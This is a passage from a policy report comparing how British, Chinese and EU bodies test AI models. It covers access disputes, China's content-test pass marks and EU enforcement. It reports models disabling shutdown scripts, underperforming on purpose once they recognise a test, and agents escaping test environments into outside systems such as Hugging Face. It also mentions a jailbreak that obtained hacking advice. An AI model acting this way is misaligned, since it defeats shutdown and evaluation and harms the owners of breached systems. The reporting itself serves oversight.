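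Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the new AI Taskforce, a unit that drives the government's AI strategy and looks for growth from it. Such links between the institute and the government help findings reach the people who make decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted them among the reasons the British institute appears to have more influence in government than CAISI. They also mean that someone who helped shape the Prime Minister's AI policy helped lead tests that might have shown it to be unsafe. The government did announce the arrangement, whereas CAISI officials have reportedly been asked to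 answer to the White House informally.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that Parliament's Business and Trade Committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The institute had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. This looks more like discourtesy than politics, but because the institute has no statute, it needs to answer to Parliament in some other way.

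Money is less of a worry. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express, says the government has backed the institute with £360 million. That sum must cover several years, since estimates put the institute's annual funding at six to eight times CAISI's $10 million. The money pays for about 100 staff from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. Ministers could cut it without repealing any law, though neither party has tried to.

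### Access by permission

The institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, all in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, another written answer (Narayan, 2025). In September 2026 it turned out that the companies' consent was not always enough.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. This concern is reasonable for a model that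 can break into networks, because each additional holder could leak it. But the institute also finds faults before release, and delaying its tests leaves less time to fix them.

It is uncertain how much access the institute lost. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's report of the reversal. De Zoete had written about Mythos 5.1 before either report appeared.

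Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The episode matters more for credibility than the renaming does. If the institute publishes nothing about a future American model, the reason may now be that the US government denied it access. If British officials believe that access depends on American goodwill, they also have a reason to judge American models leniently, whether or not anyone has asked them to.

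### Doing business with the companies it tests

The government announced the institute's new name and a deal with Anthropic in the same press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the deal, and the government said that similar agreements with other leading AI companies would follow. Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could help British agencies improve public services, and in the same statement he promised to keep working with the institute.

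Anthropic is therefore a possible supplier to the government that tests its models, and ministers who have praised a partnership with the company will not welcome a report that its product is unsafe. Keeping the negotiators and the testers in separate units helps. It would help more if the government published the terms of the institute's access, so that outsiders could see whether a commercial deal ever depended on them.

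People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Onwurah to Narayan, called this a "clear conflict of interest". Her complaint concerns ARIA, not the institute, but it shows how small the group of people working across government and AI companies is.

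### What it has published

The institute has still reported bad news about American products. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days later. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* summarises them as a warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic was itself saying publicly that Mythos was dangerous, however, which makes the findings weaker evidence of the institute's independence.

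Findings about safeguards are a better test, since developers don't want to hear that their protections fail. According to the New York Times report, the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. Its testers took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. Transformer noted that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found, and that the same is true of OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6.

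A peer raised the Fable findings in Parliament four days after the American export controls. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the peer said the institute had found ways round the safeguards before the launch, some of which might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the faults first. Anthropic's statement that no tester found a universal jailbreak may also be true, because a method that works for one kind of request can fail for others. The minister confirmed the institute had tested the models but did not take up the suggestion that it should have the power to delay a launch.

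The record has two weaknesses. Some of the institute's results appear only in documents written by the developers, who decide how to describe their own faults. And the government will not say which models the institute has examined. Google had let it test Gemini 3 before release, and a parliamentarian asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. In the written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) declined to give a "running commentary". Readers cannot tell how many results are unpublished or which companies refused.

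The institute is more open about its methods. Inspect, the software it built for running evaluations, is free for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. Sharing the software lets others look for faults in how the tests run without revealing the secret questions.

Britain also has less reason than the United States to bias the results. No British-owned company makes a frontier model, and the institute's joint work with CAISI on a Chinese model reached conclusions close to CAISI's own. The government does want international standing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain at the United Nations as an "honest broker" and proposed a leading role for the institute in AI safety. This framing is also strategic, but it works only as long as other countries trust the institute's tests.

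### Do the parties differ?

Labour and the Conservatives hardly differ over the institute itself. In the June debate, the Conservative Lord Harper listed it among the things Britain does well, and pointed out that his party had set it up and Labour had kept it. The Labour peer Baroness Alexander said the issues were "too big for us to play politics with".

The disagreement is about legislation, and it is more within the parties than between them. Labour promised in the 2024 King's Speech to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models. Almost two years later, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, asked why the government had dropped the policy. Among the Conservatives, Lord Holmes wanted an AI bill covering every sector, while Lord Young wanted no new regulator. Young argued that Anthropic's decision to submit Mythos to the institute for testing showed that companies have a commercial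 incentive to take safety seriously.

Since then the government has left the question open. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say whether that included a legal basis for the institute.

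## China: tests of political content and tests of extreme risk

In China, a company must send the regulator a safety assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, whereas UK AISI can test only the models that developers agree to hand over. Part of the Chinese assessment measures how the model handles politics. Chinese institutes also study severe risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and the loss of human control, but that work consists mostly of guidance and research. Both are called AI safety, although a model's result on the political tests is very weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon.

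The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it doesn't help to separate the two kinds of test. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) issued the national standard for chatbots, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Its official English title refers to "security requirements", but its American translators preferred "safety" because most of the text concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate attacks.

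### What a chatbot has to pass

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the release process. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so party and state are hard to tell apart. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could shape public opinion must assess the service and file a report with the CAC.

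TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, set out what the assessment should contain in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes the document as the yardstick for the assessment that Article 17 of the interim rules requires. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced it on 1 November 2025, with the same 31 risks and pass marks.

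The developer writes the test questions. It needs at least 2,000, including a minimum number for each risk, and must update them at least once a month.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
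| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

The developer also draws up at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It then takes random samples:

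| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
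| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

*Samples and pass marks in GB/T 45654-2025.*

The label "socialist core values" covers eight risks, including promoting terrorism, promoting ethnic hatred and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The last is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the government can add subjects without amending the standard. Only three of the eight are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Under the standard's minimums, those three get at least 150 of the 2,000 questions. Discrimination, which British ministers took off UK AISI's list, gets at least 450. But the minimums for all 31 risks add up to only 1,130, and a nervous developer may well use most of the other 870 questions to test political content.

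The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks combined. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 cover one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model may fail 100 questions in the sample, so it could give a bad answer to every question about terrorism, or every question about subversion, and still pass. A reader also couldn't tell from a score of 93% whether the failures were insults to the party or breaches of copyright.

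The refusal tests show the political purpose most clearly. The list of questions that a model should answer includes at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as questions on neutral subjects such as geography. To pass, a model has to refuse the provocative questions and answer the ordinary ones, so it can't decline everything sensitive. The content test then applies to what it says about the party's history. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" counts only agreement with party positions, so it would miss the refusals.

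The content test also applies to the model's output before any later processing, so developers have a strong reason to train the desired behaviour into the model instead of relying on an outside filter. Anyone who downloads the weights of such a model gets that behaviour too, wherever they run it.

### The developer as examiner

TC260 allowed companies to do the whole assessment in-house or hire an outside agency. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legality must sign the report. They mark each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", and a company that falls short must explain what it has done and how it plans to comply. TC260-003 doesn't state what the CAC should do with a report that finds the company only partly compliant.

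The national standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it doesn't require them to keep a separate set for the final assessment. Training on these questions is sensible if the aim is to improve models' behaviour, but the resulting score will overstate how well a model handles questions it has never seen. Held-out benchmarks exist to prevent this. The monthly updates reduce the problem somewhat.

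Companies may also ignore parts of the standard. In *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far developers will follow such rules while they rush to release new models. Many of them at least know the rules well, since Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, alongside universities, state laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

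Two clauses in TC260-003 have more to do with rivalry between states than with what a chatbot says. A company that builds its service on another company's foundation model must use one filed with the regulator, which rules out unfiled foreign models, however safe they are. The company must also assess the "continuity and stability" of its chip and software supply. An ordinary safety test would not cover where the chips came from, although suddenly losing access to them could disrupt a service.

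### Politics without an opposition

Politics enters Chinese AI safety testing early, when officials define harm. The tests don't become partisan in the British or American sense, because no opposition party can accuse the CAC of rigging a test for the government's benefit or promise to change it after an election.

Some of those definitions are a legitimate choice of priorities. Most governments would want a chatbot to refuse to promote terrorism. But a true statement can count as "harming the national image", so a model that accurately described an official's corruption might fail on that item, however strong the evidence for its answer. This is politicisation, even though the standard does it openly, because political interest decides which answers count as unsafe.

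Publishing the Chinese standard has some value. Anyone can read its 31 risks and pass marks, whereas the American government has kept the whole text of its 2026 testing framework secret. A foreign buyer who reads the Chinese standard will understand that a pass means the model complies with Chinese content law, not that it is harmless.

Both standards require providers to tell users about a service's limits, the models behind it and its use of personal data, but neither requires anyone to publish test scores. Outsiders therefore can't see whether the CAC treats a favoured company more gently than its rivals, or which subjects cause the most failures. The rules have also become harder to get. SAMR and SAC issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025, but TC260 put it online only at the end of June. A companion standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial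 Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, also became final in April, but CSET could find no public copy of the final text when it published its translation of the draft. CSET calls such delays a step backward in transparency.

### Severe risks on paper

The list of 31 risks does not mention hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, the main subjects of British and American government tests. One sentence in TC260-003 did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it came with no test or pass mark, and the main text of the national standard omits it.

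These subjects appear instead in a document that TC260 revises every September under the CAC's guidance. The first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), already included a loss-of-control scenario. According to Outlook India, the framework did not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power.

Version 2.0 followed in 2025. China Daily reported that the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, developed it with research institutes and companies. Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, count nearly 30 risks in it. Several were new or much fuller than before:

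- Terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Developers should keep sensitive material on these subjects out of the training data.
- Criminals might turn open-weight models into malicious ones, and a fault in a popular model could spread to everything that others build on it. The only remedy on offer is to strengthen the assessment of such faults.
- People might lose control of advanced systems. Humans should keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

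The point about open weights is awkward for Beijing, which has generally supported the open-weight models that Chinese companies have become known for. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risk.

Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, names the CAC's own data and technology centre among the drafters. Much of the new material is about AI agents. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may take system privileges without authorisation, refuse instructions, deceive its evaluators and hide its real abilities. A box on unexpected behaviour gives examples from industry reports. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, and one broke out of its test environment and into real outside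 systems to improve its score. The box doesn't name a company, but the last example fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

TC260 rightly concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations. It also threatens the release test, because a model that recognises an assessment could give the approved answers there and different ones later. The national standard's only defence against this is the general duty to monitor a service after launch.

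The framework is non-binding guidance, but Sheehan and Singer point out that Chinese officials tend to turn such guidance into standards quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and rules for labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

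### Who tests for severe risk

China has no single counterpart to UK AISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing bodies that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state research institute CAICT. The association has the government's support and gives foreign institutes a point of contact, but it doesn't regulate and can't delay a model's release. Its members report to different authorities, so they don't necessarily agree on what to test.

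The most detailed Chinese scheme for frontier risks is a risk management framework published in July 2025 by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It sets yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards, and red lines, which mark risks so serious that developers should suspend work or withdraw the model. The laboratory's first tests covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, self-replication and related dangers. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion.

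These tests are much more like the British and American ones than like GB/T 45654. Results were published as well as thresholds, so outsiders could argue with both. But companies can release models in China without using this voluntary scheme. The same laboratory is also listed as a drafter of TC260-003, so Chinese experts on political content and on extreme risk can't be divided into a loyal camp and an independent one, even though their tests measure different things.

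Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's evaluations of frontier risks lagged behind America's. Version 2.0 of China's national framework called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". A later case suggests that China still had work to do. In August 2026 researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at UK AISI, Outlook India reported. Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters.

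### Chinese views of foreign warnings

American warnings about AI can look self-serving to Chinese officials. An official who reads Amodei's argument about the democracies' lead, for example, may conclude that Americans see safety as a reason to keep China behind.

That suspicion has entered the official framework. In the same chapter that warns of deceptive models, TC260 says that "certain countries" (个别国家) use export controls and technological monopoly to "maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain" (恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链). It classes this supply chain risk as inherent to AI, alongside biased algorithms and poisoned data. This is plainly strategic framing, since trade restrictions are government actions, not properties of a model. The risk is still a practical one for developers who may run out of chips, as TC260-003 had recognised two years earlier.

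Other officials take the danger seriously but disagree about its source. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that American models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He evidently believes the American claims about what these models can do, and worries about who has them. Wang Lihong of the CAC, speaking on 1 September, was more concerned with the models' own behaviour, and called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems.

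Asked about the alarm in the American AI industry, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did not question the warnings, but he rejected the idea that the people giving them should write the rules. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he said safeguards were needed to stop AI "getting out of control". He added that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own" and that the United Nations should have the main role.

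Scholars vary in the same way. Weng's *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* compares extreme AI risks to "Chernobyl disasters" and argues that existing research pays too little attention to their possible consequences. Weng works at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, so the fear of catastrophe isn't confined to researchers with foreign contacts. A draft paper from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案（征求意见稿）* (Global AI governance and the China solution), stresses that AI could change the balance of power between states (改变国家间力量对比). Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

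The Fable 5 controls gave Chinese sceptics evidence that American warnings about AI were sincere and evidence that they served containment, which can both be true. Washington is unlikely to have acted against a leading American company if it had made up the danger to influence foreigners, but the rule it chose was aimed at foreign users.

### Concern, diplomacy or both

Foreign analysts have to decide how much of China's own safety work to believe. To assess version 2.0 of the framework, Sheehan and Singer asked whom it was written for. They reasoned that it should be read first as diplomacy if the audience was foreign, but that it more likely reflected what officials thought and planned to do if the audience was Chinese.

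There is evidence that the framework is meant partly for a foreign audience. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, the government's proposal for international rules, and released English texts of both early versions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC promised in its statement on version 2.0 to promote "the inclusive sharing of technological achievements worldwide". That offer is attractive to countries that American export controls have shut out.

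Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that the framework was mainly for domestic use. It had already led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week. A week later, at the United Nations, China instead presented a vague plan for spreading the use of AI. Their argument about the venue also applies to version 3.0. The foreign ministry cited the new text a day after its release, shortly before Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks with Trump. But the release again took place during the annual cybersecurity week, so the summit probably didn't determine the date.

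The contents of 3.0 are stronger evidence of a diplomatic purpose than its timing is. The text includes the passage on export controls and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as an authoritative platform for global governance. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews, reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Neither principle would help an engineer make a model safer. The commentary argues that Americans see the danger as AI escaping human control, while China sees it as AI escaping the order of state and society. This contrast is too simple, because 3.0 also discusses at length models that escape human control, but it explains why ideological security and runaway agents can appear in the same list.

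Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology and a named drafter of TC260-003, has both drawn attention to extreme risks and promoted China's approach to AI governance, and he may well be sincere in both. In a Chinese explanation of version 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer quote, he called its attention to existential risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, one of the most important changes. In English, he told China Daily that the measures showed China's "openness and willingness to cooperate", and the newspaper reported his view that they offered "a China solution to global AI governance".

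The burdens the government is willing to impose on companies are better evidence of its priorities than any of these statements. It has clearly imposed them to control political content. The CAC let the chatbot industry wait for months in 2023, and CSET attributes the standards to the leadership's worry about output the party finds objectionable. The government has asked for much less on severe risks. Its principles in 3.0 make innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and since early 2026 it has pushed for AI in every industry.

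This may be changing for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other ministries listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. According to Outlook India, China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse said would be the first in the world. The change would be clearer if the final standard included a test of whether an agent stays within its limits, with a sample size and pass mark as definite as those for political content.

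## The European Union: testing inside a regulator

British and American testers examine models that companies agree to hand over. In the European Union, the AI Office can order a company to supply documents and can test its model without the company's agreement. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can fine the company. It enforces the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

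Makers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This list is wider than the present remit of CAISSI or UK AISI. It also rests on a statute, so a commissioner could not narrow it in a speech, as Kyle did in Britain. A commissioner can still set priorities within it. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology, said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

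### From suspicion to penalty

A legal analysis, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, describes most of the route that a case can take:

1. The AI Office learns of a possible problem. The source may be the developer's own incident report, a warning from the Act's scientific panel or a complaint from a business that builds on the model.
2. The Commission sends the developer a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
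3. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
4. The Commission can require the developer to correct a fault. In serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU.
5. Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for ignoring a request, answering misleadingly or obstructing an evaluation.

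The office requests information before it runs tests, so its early evidence consists largely of what companies write about themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

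An evaluation by the Commission would be better evidence, partly because the developer could challenge the resulting decision in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to defend its test design. Reports that carry no penalty, such as CAISI's on Chinese models, rarely face such scrutiny.

The route offers less protection on publication. Mondaq expects the authorities to publicise measures against particular companies only "in some cases". If clean results stay private, readers won't know how many models passed.

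### The scientific panel

The Act provides for a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The European Commission has appointed 60, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three members. The panel includes two Americans and one Chinese national, so it would be hard to dismiss as a European lobby. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest.

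The panel can alert the office to a systemic risk and advises it on how to evaluate models. The Act also allows the Commission to appoint panel members or other outside experts to carry out an evaluation. This is a safeguard because an expert with a university post has less to lose than an official by reporting unwelcome findings. But the Commission selects the panel and decides how to respond to its warnings.

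One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is closer to the AI Office than the word "independent" suggests. He is also its Lead Scientific Adviser, a post that covers "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing. He may do both jobs scrupulously, but a critic of the office would not accept him as an outside check on it.

The panel also started late. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's "qualified alerts" for a year from August 2025, until it could enforce the rules itself. The Commission announced the panel's members only in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year.

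Anthropic announced its first Mythos model during those months. UK AISI tested it within days, while the Commission was still talking to Anthropic about cybersecurity models the company did not yet offer in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired several outside specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. One of them was METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own.

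### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq says 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler adds that they were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can fine a model's developer for ignoring one.

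The Commission sent one set of requests, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. It sent the other, about security, to developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital reports that the Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they follow up the evaluators' safety recommendations. The Commission was therefore checking tests done by others before it had run any itself.

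OpenAI and Anthropic drew further attention because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

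Developers have to report serious incidents, and Virkkunen said these two had. But she admitted the Commission still had no overall view and had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

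The AI Office has much stronger legal powers than UK AISI, but it has not published an evaluation of any model, so outsiders have no test results to judge.

A lack of staff may partly explain this. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the office had 145 people in July 2026, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

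The agent cases may also fail on a point of law. The Act has exemptions for research, and some lawyers say it does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during the test phase, but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court rejected both arguments, the Commission would lose without anyone having decided whether the models were dangerous.

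### An enforcer with other jobs

Virkkunen is the commissioner for security, democracy and "tech sovereignty", which means less dependence on foreign technology. In June 2026 the Commission proposed favouring European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The AI Office also promotes European AI companies, which it was inviting in November to present their products to a network of centres that help businesses adopt digital technology. If the office found an American model unsafe, it would be helping those companies.

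Trade policy creates the opposite incentive, because the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States on behalf of the whole EU. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A Commission worried about tariffs has a reason to be lenient with American developers, or at least to delay a finding until a trade dispute has eased.

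Readers cannot tell which of these two pressures was stronger in a particular case, so the pressures do not cancel out. Americans who suspect protectionism will discount a finding against OpenAI, and Europeans who suspect timidity will discount one that clears the company. Those Europeans should, however, find a penalty more convincing if it is imposed during a trade dispute.

The Commission is also under pressure to show that its law works. Before enforcement began, researchers and advocacy groups wrote to the Commission's leaders that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. They are right that penalties deter nobody if they are never used. But a regulator that needs an early success may be tempted to pursue the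 easiest target instead of the most dangerous model.

Senior figures have already commented on the open cases. On 11 September, less than three weeks after the first requests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. His remarks had a factual basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted the break-ins. But the Commission, for which he was speaking, had yet to decide whether the companies had broken the AI Act.

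By November, Virkkunen was citing the Hugging Face attack to argue for global AI rules at the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The attack is a fair example of a danger that crosses borders. But if her officials concluded that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, they would weaken the Commission's diplomatic case.

The Commission could reduce these conflicts without changing the law. The AI Office's technical staff, or experts from the panel, could publish their test results before the commissioners decide on a penalty. Outsiders could then see whether the penalty matched the evidence.

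### Censorship, discrimination and three different laws

American officials often attack Europe's digital rules as a group, but their complaints concern three laws with different purposes.

| Law | What it governs | Case in 2026 | Main American complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | The market power of the largest platforms | Fine announced for Google | Discrimination against American companies |
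| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks on online platforms | Investigation of X over its Grok tool | Censorship |
| AI Act | AI models and the uses of AI | Requests for information to more than 30 companies | Burdensome regulation |

The censorship charge, which Vice President JD Vance made in Paris in February 2025, is mainly about the Digital Services Act, because that law affects what platforms remove. The Commission usually answers that the law concerns content that is already illegal, and that the EU's digital rules apply to every company doing business there, wherever it is based.

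Grok, a chatbot built into X, brings AI into that dispute. The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The case falls under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, and it is a poor example of political censorship, whatever one thinks of the Digital Services Act as a whole.

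The charge that the AI Act is censorship would be stronger if the AI Office began to grade models on their political answers. The terms "harmful manipulation" and "threats to fundamental rights" are broad enough that a future Commission could try this. So far the reported requests have covered security, outside evaluation, monitoring, incidents and copyright. Unlike China's release test, none of these requires a model to take a political position.

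The more serious charge against the AI Act is that it discriminates against American companies. Its rules for the most capable models fall mainly on those companies, but this does not prove bias, because they make most of the models. The Commission also sent requests to companies in Europe and Asia, and Virkkunen told dpa that several Chinese firms had received binding ones. Europe is also not alone in investigating OpenAI, since a Republican senator is leading an investigation into the same break-in.

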